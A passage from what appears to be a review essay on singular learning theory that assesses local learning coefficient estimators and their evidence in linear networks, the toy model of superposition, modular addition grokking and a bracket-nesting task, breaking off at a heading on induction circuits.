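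The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range, both at the parameter that generated the data and at one that ordinary training found. Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and rejects inaccurate moves. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units each, the two samplers agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that small batches caused little error there, but nobody knows the true value for that network, so both samplers could have shared an error.

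The test on linear networks was limited in how small an error it could detect, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all solutions, while the experiments measured the LLC at a randomly chosen one. In a two-matrix network with 100 units per layer and a target of rank 50, the formula gives 4,687.5, but the true LLC is 5,000 at any solution where one of the matrices is invertible. A perfect estimate at such a solution would seem almost 7% too high.

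Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this problem by generating solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They compared five samplers on the most degenerate solutions, in networks of up to 100 million weights, and on more typical solutions, in networks of up to about 10,000 weights because the exact calculation for these becomes too slow in larger networks. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, which training from small weights tends to approach.

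Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, did better in large networks and ranked pairs of networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes. They overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

### Settings, slopes and noise

The good results depended on careful tuning. For the largest networks, Lau and colleagues used a step size 25 times smaller and chains five times longer than for the smallest. They used only the last tenth of every chain, and some chains still diverged. The spring needs tuning too. If it is too strong, it outweighs the loss, and the estimate reflects little of the geometry. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the usual compromise, a spring loose enough for the sampler to explore the whole minimum but tight enough to keep it out of neighbouring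 ones.

Researchers can tell when the settings are wrong on a linear network because they know the true learning coefficient, but they have no true value to compare with on a language model. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD can give plausible but inaccurate estimates without obvious warning, while RMSPropSGLD's failures are usually obvious. When they measured single attention heads in a small transformer during training, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves and SGLD didn't.

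No theorem explains why this sampling works. The standard convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance, but the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N. With two layers, the gradient can grow with the cube of the distance, so a sampler that strays too far may overshoot and land even further away. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard which region a chain explores as a central open question. The question also matters in practice, because some chains in Pythia-1B leave the region where the model's predictions stay the same.

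Linear networks are also too easy a test of the estimator, because their λ is always half the local codimension (the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions), as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out. In general, λ can be lower. The duplicated tanh units in the previous section had a codimension of 3 but an LLC of 5/4 rather than 3/2, because the loss rose with the fourth power in one direction. Accurate estimates on linear networks don't guarantee that the estimator handles such directions correctly.

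Checkpoints from the middle of training raise a different problem, because they usually lie on a slope. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the simplest case, where the loss has a constant slope g and no curvature. The sampler slides downhill until the spring stops it, and the estimate is −t²h²g², where t is the inverse temperature and h is how far the spring lets each weight move. With t = 1,000, h = 0.01 and g = 0.1, the estimate is −1, although a true learning coefficient can't be negative. Because the estimate depends on the slope as well as the spring, its changes during training may partly reflect changes in slope.

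Another way to estimate λ is to measure the variance of the loss along the chain. If the volume of low-loss parameters is proportional to ε^λ, this variance is λ/t², so multiplying it by t² gives λ. This doesn't require knowing the loss at the minimum, although a slope still distorts the estimate, this time upwards. The losses are computed on small random batches, and differences between batches add to the variance. Cai estimates this extra variance by evaluating each parameter on several batches, and subtracts it.

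Cai's correction made a large difference in five small networks trained on handwritten digits, where batch noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. The raw measure fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run, while the corrected one reached a low in mid-training and then rose. This matters because the timing claim relies on such turning points. The usual estimator averages losses instead of taking their variance, so it doesn't have this bias. However, noisy gradients disturb the sampler under either method, and Cai's correction doesn't fix that.

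### Do exact singularities matter at finite sample sizes?

Dmitry Vaintrob has used the estimator in his research on modular addition, but he doubts that singularities explain its results. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that Watanabe's formulas hold for any fixed network once the sample is large enough. He objects that for a network with very many weights, the formulas may require far more samples than any real dataset contains. In the worst case, the required number of samples grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

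He also argues that exact singularities are fragile. If the true loss differs even slightly from a singular one, the limit will generally be that of a nonsingular loss, apart from flat directions built into the architecture. In the eight-weight network, for example, let B be a diagonal matrix with both diagonal entries equal to 0.01. It has rank 2, so λ is exactly 2. But within a ball of radius one, at loss tolerances far above 0.0001, the low-loss region is almost the same as for B = 0, and its volume shrinks with an exponent of about 1.5. A Bayesian learner would need well over 10,000 samples to notice the difference (if the noise in the data has variance one), so the exact coefficient is the wrong number to use for smaller samples.

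Vaintrob's main point is that real weight matrices have no natural cutoff below which singular values can be treated as zero, as the small entries in this example could be. Their singular values often fall off roughly as a power law, i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the hundredth singular value is 0.16 and the two-hundredth is 0.12. Any cutoff would discard a channel almost as strong as one it keeps. According to Vaintrob, the singular prediction is then wrong even about the growth rate of the free energy. He omits most of the calculation, so this claim is harder to assess than his general argument.

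His other example is a mean-field analysis of networks that learn modular addition, in which the weights of each neuron behave like independent draws from a fixed distribution. The leading term of the free energy comes from that distribution and, unlike a true learning coefficient, need not be a rational number.

One can accept all this and still defend the measurements. The estimator works at a finite temperature and never takes the limit, so it measures effective degeneracy, which is how fast the volume of acceptable parameters shrinks at a particular tolerance. For the matrix with entries of 0.01, an estimate near 1.5 at a coarse tolerance would still show that the network does almost nothing that matters at that scale. Cai similarly distinguishes between the result of one finite chain, the average at a given scale, and the limiting coefficient. Vaintrob largely agrees. He calls the experiments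 very good and thinks researchers should describe them in terms from physics, such as heat capacity, instead of as evidence about singularities.

I think this defence succeeds, but it has a price.

The theorems about free energy and generalisation concern the limiting coefficient, so they are no longer guaranteed to hold for the measured value. Lau and colleagues mention a related quantity, the "learning capacity", which can be seen as a finite-sample version of the coefficient. It levels off at very small and very large sample sizes, with a sharp transition in between. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* avoids the limit by measuring the volume at a chosen cutoff, so its method can also be used far from a minimum.

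The tests on linear networks don't settle the dispute, because their targets have an unusually clear gap between zero and nonzero singular values. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, every singular value of the target is, by construction, either exactly zero or between about 0.37 and 2.7. Vaintrob says real weight matrices lack this kind of gap. A better test would use targets with power-law singular values and run the estimator at several temperatures. Vaintrob says the exact Bayesian answer for two-layer linear networks can be calculated from the singular values, so researchers could check whether the estimator matches it at each temperature.

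## The toy model of superposition

Deep linear networks can't store more quantities than they have dimensions, but larger nonlinear networks apparently do so routinely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a very small network that also does this, hoping to explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. The network is useful here because its solutions can be drawn as shapes on paper. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for its loss and calculated the learning coefficients of several solutions.

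### Six features in two dimensions

The network is an autoencoder, which means that it learns to reproduce its own input. The input x is a list of numbers called features, most of which are zero. A matrix W with two rows compresses x into a point in the plane. The transpose of the same matrix expands that point again (the weights are "tied"), and the network then adds a bias b to each output and applies a ReLU:

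f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature i has a column W_i of the matrix, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. If only feature i is active, with strength μ, the network's output for feature j is ReLU(μ·W_i·W_j + b_j). This should be μ when j is i and zero otherwise. A nonzero output for an inactive feature is called interference.

Elhage and colleagues trained such a network on five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones as arrows at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two, although their arrows could no longer all be at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, helps because the ReLU removes negative interference and because sparse features are rarely active at the same time, which is when they would interfere.

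Chen and colleagues studied the extreme case in which exactly one feature is active at a time, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their main example has six features and 18 weights, of which 12 are in W and 6 are biases. The most important solutions are regular polygons with a feature at each corner.

In the square, four arrows of length 1 each point at right angles to their neighbours, and their biases are zero. An active feature produces no output at the two neighbouring corners and a negative value at the opposite corner, and the ReLU sets this value to zero. The square therefore reproduces four features perfectly and loses the other two.

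The hexagon has room for all six features, but they interfere because neighbouring arrows are only 60 degrees apart. Biases of about −0.62 suppress most of the interference, with some loss of accuracy. A feature at full strength gives an output of 1.13 instead of 1, plus 0.25 at each of its two neighbours, and a feature weaker than about 0.35 gives no output. The pentagon is a compromise that reproduces five features fairly well and loses the sixth.

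A lost feature can have a negative bias, which makes its output always zero, or a bias of 1/12, which makes its output always equal to the feature's average value. Each lost feature that outputs the average instead of zero reduces the loss by about 0.007. In squares, a large negative bias can also switch off a corner.

Combining these options gives 18 families of critical points, which are parameters where the gradient of the loss is zero and training slows down or stops. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their catalogue is complete, but they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points whenever there are at least as many features as corners.

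### Why the pentagon has a coefficient of 7

The table lists the solutions that matter below. The estimates come from SGLD, with standard deviations across chains in brackets.

| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one corner off and two guesses | 0.153 | unknown | 4.1 (0.7) |
| Square | 0.111 | unknown | 5.3 (0.04) |
| Square with one guess | 0.104 | unknown | 5.8 (1.5) |
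| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with one guess | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The exact values of λ come from counting the directions in which the loss changes quadratically and halving that count. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so every solution has at least one flat direction. At the hexagon, the loss changes quadratically in the other 17 directions, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the lost feature's bias and the two weights of its arrow can also vary without changing the loss, as long as the arrow stays short and the bias negative. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7. If the network instead outputs the lost feature's average, the bias has to be exactly 1/12 and the arrow has to have length zero, so λ goes back up to 8.5.

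This link between learned structure and degeneracy in a nonlinear network is calculated and does not depend on the estimator. But the deflationary reading predicts the same link, since the pentagon's lower coefficient comes from its three unused weights. The link also does not involve singular points in the geometrical sense, because the parameters around the standard pentagon that have the same loss form a smooth surface.

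The coefficient doesn't measure the number of features either. It is 8.5 for both the hexagon, which represents six, and the pentagon with a guess, which represents five. The loss has 17 quadratic directions and one flat direction near each solution. If both are local minima, as they appear to be, no coordinate-independent measurement of how far the loss rises nearby could distinguish them, as with some of the linear networks.

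Watanabe's theorems don't directly apply to the squares, because the loss isn't analytic there. Neighboring arrows in a square are exactly perpendicular, and the formula for the loss changes when the angle between two arrows crosses 90 degrees. With only four features, Chen and colleagues obtained a learning coefficient of 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 for the square, depending on the side from which they approached it. They have only estimates for squares with six features.

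To get those estimates, Chen and colleagues chose the sampler's step size by hand for each group of solutions and discarded chains that moved into a region of lower loss. Even so, the estimate for the pentagon with a guess is about 17% too high. The estimates still rank the solutions more or less correctly, which is what the later experiments need.

### The posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon

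The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon but a higher coefficient, so the free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour the pentagon on small samples and the hexagon on large ones. The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.02055 per sample, but it incurs a complexity penalty of 1.5·log n, plus a constant penalty of about 2.75 because its weights are larger and the prior (a standard normal distribution) makes large weights less likely. The hexagon's total advantage in loss equals the combined penalty at n = 601.

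Chen and colleagues checked this by sampling from the actual posterior. For each sample size n, they generated ten datasets, ran six chains on each, and sorted the sampled parameters by the number of corners and positive biases. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between n = 600 and n = 700. The researchers also observed the switch from square to pentagon that the formula predicts for five features.

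This is good evidence that the asymptotic formula can work at modest sample sizes, which the theory doesn't guarantee. However, the close agreement depends partly on the constant. Without it, the predicted switch would come at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues assume that the main part of this constant comes from the prior, and they acknowledge that such lower-order terms are poorly understood. The test also covers a limited range of sample sizes, because below n = 400 many sampled parameters don't clearly belong to any polygon, and by n = 4,000 most chains stay stuck near where they started.

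### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

The switch at n = 600 is a Bayesian transition, which is visible only when comparing posteriors for different amounts of data. A dynamical transition happens in a single training run on a fixed dataset, when the parameter leaves one critical point and settles near another. It appears on a plot of the loss as a sudden drop between two plateaus.

Chen and colleagues looked for dynamical transitions by training networks on 1,000 samples, starting from slightly perturbed squares. Their main example begins near a square with one corner switched off and two guesses, moves to a square with one guess, and ends at a pentagon. The estimated LLC rises at each step as the loss falls from 0.153 to 0.104 and then to 0.069. Carefully tuned LLC estimates for the three solutions are 4.1, 5.8 and 7.7. In another 400 runs started from posterior samples, the plateaus again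 matched the catalogued critical points, and those with lower loss generally had higher estimated LLCs.

The LLC jumps when the network gains a corner. This supports the timing claim better than most evidence can, because the structure is visible in the weights. But only seven of 30 random seeds produced such a transition, according to an appendix that plots those runs.

Chen and colleagues propose that every dynamical transition has a "Bayesian antecedent", meaning that the posterior would switch between the same two solutions at some sample size. Because training moves to lower loss, in the simplest case a Bayesian antecedent only requires the LLC to rise. It rose in every transition they saw. For two of the transitions between squares, the predicted sample sizes were so small that Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether a Bayesian switch exists.

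The hypothesis is fairly weak. It doesn't imply that training visits solutions in the same order as the posterior, and in this model training doesn't. The Bayesian switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared in training, even though the training sets had 1,000 samples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. Instead, some training runs went from the pentagon to the pentagon with a guess. The formula puts the Bayesian switch between those two at about n = 1,600. At n = 1,000 it still gives odds of roughly 30 to 1 for the plain pentagon, and the hexagon overtakes both well before n = 1,600. This fits poorly with the working hypothesis that training at a given step resembles the posterior at some sample size.

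Gradient descent can get stuck at the pentagon instead of reaching the hexagon. If the lost feature has a short arrow and a clearly negative bias, its output is zero for every input, so small changes to its three weights don't affect the loss. The gradient for those weights is then zero, and gradient descent can't bring the feature back. A posterior sampler can, because it also moves at random. The flat directions that trap gradient descent also give the pentagon its low coefficient.

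Neubauer and Assis saw many such dead features in a much larger set of experiments, described in an unreviewed post on the forum LessWrong. They report that they reproduced the results of Chen and colleagues, then trained 4,000 networks using 200 seeds, ten levels of sparsity and two kinds of starting point. Networks that started from random squares seldom became hexagons, and dead features seemed to be the main reason for their higher average loss.

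Solutions with lower loss again tended to have higher LLC estimates, but Neubauer and Assis warn against comparing estimates across levels of sparsity. The number of corners isn't enough to predict the estimate. Among the randomly initialized networks at sparsity 0.811, those with the lowest and highest estimates were both squares.

Polygons appear only in small models, and in larger ones "phase transition" can refer to a different kind of change. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow networks, some features had arrows of substantial length and the rest had almost none, even though all the features were equally common. Above a critical width, every feature had an arrow. This transition occurs as the architecture changes,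 with sample size and training time held fixed.

In their formula, the loss for an unrepresented feature is the feature's variance, which is the error from always guessing the average. In the six-feature model, a feature guessed this way adds as much to λ as a represented one. If that also holds in large networks, which nobody seems to have checked, the LLC could be a poor guide to how many features a network represents.

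### A re-test with 20 seeds

In 2026 a researcher posted on LessWrong a more sceptical test of whether the LLC can show that a circuit is forming. The post is unreviewed and based on one person's experiments, which again use a toy model of superposition with two hidden dimensions.

The event of interest is a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, which measures how evenly the matrix uses the available dimensions. In a clean run, the effective rank stays near 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00. Of 20 runs with identical settings but different seeds, only about a quarter showed this jump, and about one in five got permanently stuck in a poor solution. When a clean jump occurred, the LLC was consistently higher there than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

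The post presents the missing jumps as a serious problem for the field, but they are consistent with the 2023 results, in which about three quarters of the seeds also had no transition. They show that transitions are rare under these conditions, not that the LLC fails to detect them. They are a good reason not to draw conclusions from one seed. The positive finding is based on only about five runs.

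Comparing levels of sparsity gives stronger evidence against treating a large drift in the LLC as a sign that superposition is forming. At sparsity 0.3, features are active most of the time, and the network keeps exactly two of them without any superposition, so there is no transition to detect. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as it did at the standard sparsity of 0.7.

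There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, it compares LLC estimates across levels of sparsity, which Neubauer and Assis advise against because a different data distribution changes the size of the loss and therefore possibly the scale of the estimate. Second, a network that learns to represent two features has still learned something, so some rise in the LLC is expected. These objections help explain the drift, but they don't make the LLC a better detector, because a user who doesn't already know what the network is learning can't correct for them.

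The re-test also found that features emerged around step 700, while the effective rank jumped much later, and that the measurable change in the LLC coincided with that jump. If this holds up, it is evidence against the general timing claim, because the features formed without a clear change in the LLC.

However, it doesn't directly test the transitions that Chen and colleagues describe. Every regular polygon with three or more corners uses both dimensions equally, so its effective rank is exactly 2. Going from a square to a pentagon adds a feature but doesn't change the effective rank. Also, the exact coefficients hold in the limit of one active feature at a time, and the standard sparsity of 0.7 is far from that limit.

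The re-test is therefore fairly good evidence, for an unreviewed post, against using LLC drift alone to detect circuits. The post recommends using the LLC only to confirm other measurements, such as the effective rank or the lengths of the arrows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly notes that researchers have so far matched LLC changes to known events only after training and haven't yet predicted a transition.

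The calculated coefficients of 7 and 8.5 and the posterior's switch near n = 600 do not depend on how the LLC drifts during training. But these results are not enough for a detector, because they only show how degenerate each solution is once someone has identified it. Here, researchers identified the solutions by looking at the arrows.

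## Modular addition and other tasks with two solutions of equal training loss

In the toy model of superposition, the more degenerate polygons also fit the data worse, so loss and degeneracy change together. Modular addition separates the two, because a network can fit its training examples almost perfectly either by memorising them or by learning the rule behind them. Researchers also know in some detail how the network computes the rule.

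### Adding on a clock

Addition modulo p adds two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and subtracts p if the sum is at least p, so 2 + 4 = 1 when p = 5. The full addition table has p² entries, and the network trains on some of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a lookup table and the addition rule fit the training entries equally well, but only the rule also gives the entries left out of training.

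The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no hint that 3 comes after 2. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* builds on 2023 work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who took apart a small transformer that had learned the task and found an algorithm based on a few Fourier frequencies. The algorithm works roughly as follows.

1. For a frequency k, place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, and store the cosine and sine of that angle.
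2. Multiply the cosines and sines of the two inputs. The identity cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β, with its partner for sines, then gives the position of a + b. Going round the circle takes care of subtracting p.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which equals 1 only if c is correct.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies.

The last step matters because one frequency barely separates the correct answer from the others. With p = 53 and one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.993. With frequencies 1, 7 and 20 together, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.51.

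Networks often memorise their training data before they find a general solution. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that the delay can be long, an effect they named grokking. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) favours the explanation that the network moves from "lazy" training, in which the hidden features hardly change and the output layer does the fitting, to "rich" training, in which it learns new features.

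### What the two solutions should cost

Modular addition is a fairer test of the amount claim than most tasks because the algorithm is known, so one can predict how the LLC should grow before measuring it. A memorising network needs a separate constraint on its weights for each training pair, so its LLC should grow with p². A network that has learned the rule has to place p numbers on a circle and recognise p possible answers, so its LLC should grow only with p. Both solutions have a training loss near zero, so the free energy formula should favour the one with the lower LLC.

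But this tests a particular meaning of "amount of computation". A lookup table stores more information than the trigonometric algorithm but takes fewer steps to calculate an answer. If memorising networks have the higher LLC, that supports the claim that the LLC measures stored information and is evidence against the claim that it measures the number of steps.

The losses are also equal only on the training pairs. A memorising network has a high loss over the whole table, so it is not a minimum of the population loss. The experiments below therefore treat the training pairs as if they were the whole distribution. The two networks give different answers on the other pairs, so comparing them doesn't test the distinction claim.

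### The 2023 measurements

In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) report the first measurements, which they made during a weekend hackathon. They applied the SGLD estimator to networks with one hidden layer and between about 500 and 8,000 neurons. Vaintrob doubts that exact singularities explain such results.

For networks that had learned the rule, the average estimate over five runs rose almost exactly linearly with p, with a slope about double the theoretical slope for a single frequency. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the sampler was exploring solutions with at least two frequencies. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

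They replaced the addition table with a random symmetric one, which has no rule to find, so the networks could only memorise it. The LLC grew roughly in proportion to p². Up to p = 25, it matched the number of memorised entries apart from a constant offset. The quadratic fit got worse for larger tables, which they attribute to the networks being too small to memorise so many entries. With the same architecture, the memorising networks had clearly higher LLC estimates than those that generalised.

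This is good support for the amount claim in its stored-information sense, since both growth rates were predictable in advance. However, the comparison is between networks trained on two different tables rather than between two solutions for the same data. Both kinds of estimate were also reliable only at sizes between about 23 and 25.

The number of frequencies a network learned had surprisingly little effect on its LLC. At the largest p, runs learned between four and seven frequencies, yet their LLCs were all within about 10% of one another. According to Panickssery and Vaintrob, a count based on the Hessian would have given either zero or a number proportional to the number of frequencies. They explain the result by saying that the solutions using a given frequency form a surface, and that a network with several frequencies is near a point where several of these surfaces cross. As with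 u²v², the LLC at the crossing can be the same as on each surface alone.

They acknowledge that a network with several frequencies has a much lower loss than this picture implies, and they expect the result to hold only for weights of intermediate size. Under strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the LLC should grow with the number of frequencies, and under weak regularisation the estimate should break down.

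Finally, they estimated the LLC at 25 points during training. These points lie on slopes of the loss landscape, so they let the sampler move only at right angles to the initial gradient. The LLC curve closely followed the loss on unseen pairs, although the estimator used only training pairs.

### Formulas that put the solutions in the wrong order

In 2026, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues tried to calculate the two coefficients exactly. Their network has K hidden neurons that each square their input. Each neuron has 2p incoming weights w and p outgoing weights v, and adds v·(w·x)² to the output. They trained the network on squared error and described grokking as a shift from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a low LLC.

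For the memorising solution, they assume that training hasn't yet changed the hidden weights. Fitting the outgoing weights is then ordinary linear regression with pK parameters, so the LLC is at most pK/2. They also give a lower bound of p(2p − 1)/2. For the generalising solution, all the weights contribute to the LLC, but doubling w and dividing v by four leaves a neuron's output unchanged. This removes one degree of freedom per neuron, so the LLC is K(3p − 1)/2.

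In their main experiment, p is 53 and K is 1,024. The formulas then give a value between 2,783 and 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising solution, the opposite of the proposed order.

Cullen and colleagues make a point that could resolve the discrepancy: if some neurons duplicate others, K in the second formula should be replaced by the number of distinct neurons. For the generalising LLC to fall below even the upper bound for memorising, at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons could be distinct. But they also find that the final LLC grows in proportion to K, and conclude that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant neurons added. This finding is compatible with the duplication explanation only if the number of distinct neurons grows with the width but stays below about a third of it.

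The two formulas also measure different things, much as a weight-refined LLC differs from an overall one, because the first fixes the hidden weights and the second lets them vary. The second formula also appears to overestimate the LLC for these data. The training loss depends on the weights only through the network's predictions for about 1,120 pairs, which consist of about 59,500 numbers. At an ordinary solution, the LLC is half the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter these numbers, so it can't exceed about 29,800. The formula's derivation assumes that the data determine every coefficient of the network's quadratic function, which pairs of arbitrary symbols can't do.

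The measurements are more informative than the formulas. Over 100 seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak while the network was memorising and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose, with training accuracy hardly changing. The pattern also appeared with other values of p, widths, learning rates and weight decays. That is better evidence for the timing claim than the handful of transitions in the toy model. (A ridge-regression solution that fades during the training of small transformers may be a related case.)

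Yet the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a much older measure of curvature, rose and fell almost together with the LLC until grokking was over, so it would have detected grokking in this network about as well. The two diverged only afterwards, when the sum increased while the LLC kept falling and then levelled off.

The absolute size of an LLC estimate means little, because estimates for the same trained model varied by orders of magnitude when Cullen and colleagues changed the strength of the spring or the sampler's step size. This sensitivity may also partly explain why their final LLC is proportional to width, while in a 2023 study a network more than three times the size of another had only a slightly higher LLC. The two studies also used different activation functions, and nobody seems to have tested which difference matters.

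### How long grokking takes

If free energy determines which solution a network ends up with, it might also help predict how long the network takes to switch from the memorising solution to the generalising one. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested this with a formula modelled on the Arrhenius law, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to energy. The formula predicts that the logarithm of the time to switch changes linearly with the difference in free energy between the two solutions.

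Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The fitted line sloped in the predicted direction but explained little of the variation. In a second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, the line sloped opposite to the prediction. Changing the method for detecting transitions reversed the slope, so Lakkapragada calls that test inconclusive.

I don't think a better fit was likely. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the barrier that molecules must cross, not on how far their free energy drops. Two networks with the same drop in free energy could have very different barriers. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work.

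The study also checked the estimator on simpler models. For linear networks of limited rank, the estimates followed the theoretical curve but were about 13% too low. For polynomials, they fell below the expected value, which is half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval creates singularities, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. More likely, high powers of numbers below one are so small that the data hardly constrain their coefficients, which would make the model effectively degenerate without creating an exact singularity.

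A footnote mentions an unpublished attempt to compare memorising and generalising models on a sine-wave task. The memorising model, a wide ReLU network, had a lower LLC than the generalising one, a linear model built from Fourier functions. This shows that comparing LLCs across architectures can be very misleading, but it doesn't refute the amount claim within one architecture.

### Choosing between two bracket rules

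The experiments so far observe which solution training reaches, while *Patterning* tries to change it. The task is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested, so (()()) is valid and )( is not. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is incorrectly nested, such as )(. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that checks only that the counts are equal. The omitted sequences show which rule a trained transformer follows, because it rejects them if it checks nesting and accepts them if it only compares counts.

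George Wang and Daniel Murfet reason that changing the data changes the LLCs of both rules, so the right change should shift the posterior towards one of them.

To find it, they measured susceptibilities, which here predict how giving one training sequence more weight would change the LLC of a trained model. They did this for 1,024 sequences and compared the three models that best followed the nesting rule with the three that most clearly followed the counting rule. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

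- "Almost nested" sequences are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()))). Wang and Murfet predicted that these would raise the LLC of the nesting rule.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and for much of their length more brackets have closed than opened. They were meant to raise the LLC of the counting rule.

Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding more of them doesn't help distinguish between the rules. For each kind of sequence, Wang and Murfet made one new dataset with many sequences of that kind and trained 100 new models on it.

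| Training data | Change in LLC, nesting rule | Change in LLC, counting rule | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | large rise | negligible | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | large fall | smaller fall | 0.497 |

They measured the LLC changes on 15 existing models and report them in a plot, without numerical values. An accuracy near 1 means a model checks nesting, and one near 0 means it counts.

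After the first intervention, all 100 models learned to count, as intended. The second increased the share of models that check nesting, but not for the intended reason. It was meant to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but it lowered the LLCs of both rules, and the nesting rule's fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a method that assumes small changes. They say the second intervention had a weaker effect because "almost equal" sequences were already common, at about 3,700 in every 100,000 random samples, compared with about 500 "almost nested" ones.

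The first result is impressive because it was a prediction, which is rare in this literature. The measurements identified the sequences before retraining. But the result doesn't establish that the LLC was the cause. Adding thousands of near-misses also changes the gradients from the first step and may simply make nesting harder to learn. Comparing these sequences with ones chosen by a method that needs less compute, such as picking those on which models that check nesting are least confident, would show whether the LLC adds anything.

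### Fewer parameters, smaller weights or a different algorithm?

The growth rates in modular addition can be explained without assuming that geometry identifies the algorithm. Memorising takes about one constraint for each stored entry, the rule takes a number proportional to p, and the LLC grows with the number of constraints. Someone who found that a network's LLC grew linearly with p could conclude that it wasn't storing the table, but not that it was using circles and cosines. Even the count could partly reflect unused neurons, and a reader of the 2023 post asked how many of the degenerate directions came from dead neurons.

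The result about frequencies is harder to explain this way. A network with seven frequencies presumably uses more of its weights than one with four, so if the LLC simply counted the weights in use, it should be higher for seven. Panickssery and Vaintrob didn't find a higher LLC. If this holds up in more networks and at other weight sizes, it would be evidence that the LLC reflects how parts of a solution can substitute for one another. It would also be hard to reconcile with the amount claim, since seven parallel calculations are more computation than four.

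Weight size is a stronger alternative to the LLC and could explain grokking without it. On this account, weight decay penalises large weights, and the rule fits the data with smaller weights than the lookup table does, so training gradually replaces the lookup table with the rule. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that various forms of regularisation make grokking happen sooner, though researchers have disputed whether regularisation is necessary. Other candidates include the measures of simplicity listed in *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), which are based on how far data can be compressed.

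The norm of the weights (their overall size) and the LLC are different quantities. In the network with squared activations, doubling w and dividing v by four changes the norm but not the LLC. But weight decay removes most of this freedom by pushing each neuron towards the smallest weights that compute the same function, so the two may well rise and fall together in trained networks. They may also influence each other. Once a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss gets every training example right, scaling up its output scores keeps lowering the loss, so the strength of weight decay helps determine where training settles and how flat the loss is there.

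Norm alone doesn't explain why the LLC should grow with p for one kind of network and p² for the other. It might explain the bracket experiment, if the nesting rule needs larger weights to handle near-misses. None of these studies appears to compare norm and LLC as predictors of which solution a network learns. One test would be to train many networks at several strengths of weight decay, pair up those with similar norms but different solutions, and check whether the LLC still distinguishes the solutions. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that low LLCs favour simple functions in general, and constructed models give reason to doubt that they do.

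To test the distinction claim, one would want two algorithms that each compute the whole addition table. Researchers have described a candidate pair, Clock and Pizza. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as in the steps above, and the Pizza algorithm works from the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Panickssery and Vaintrob planned to write about telling them apart by inspecting the circuits, but they did not try to do so with their LLC measurements. Clock and Pizza may also be the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks which look different at the level of neurons all implement a single abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. If that is right, a difference in LLC between a Clock network and a Pizza network would reflect different implementations of the same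 algorithm.

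## Attention heads in a two-layer transformer

Researchers know the rule for modular addition in advance, but a network that predicts text learns many patterns at once, and researchers can compare its geometry only with the circuits they have reverse-engineered. The circuit they understand best in small transformers is the induction circuit, which continues phrases that have already appeared in the text.

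### How the induction circuit works

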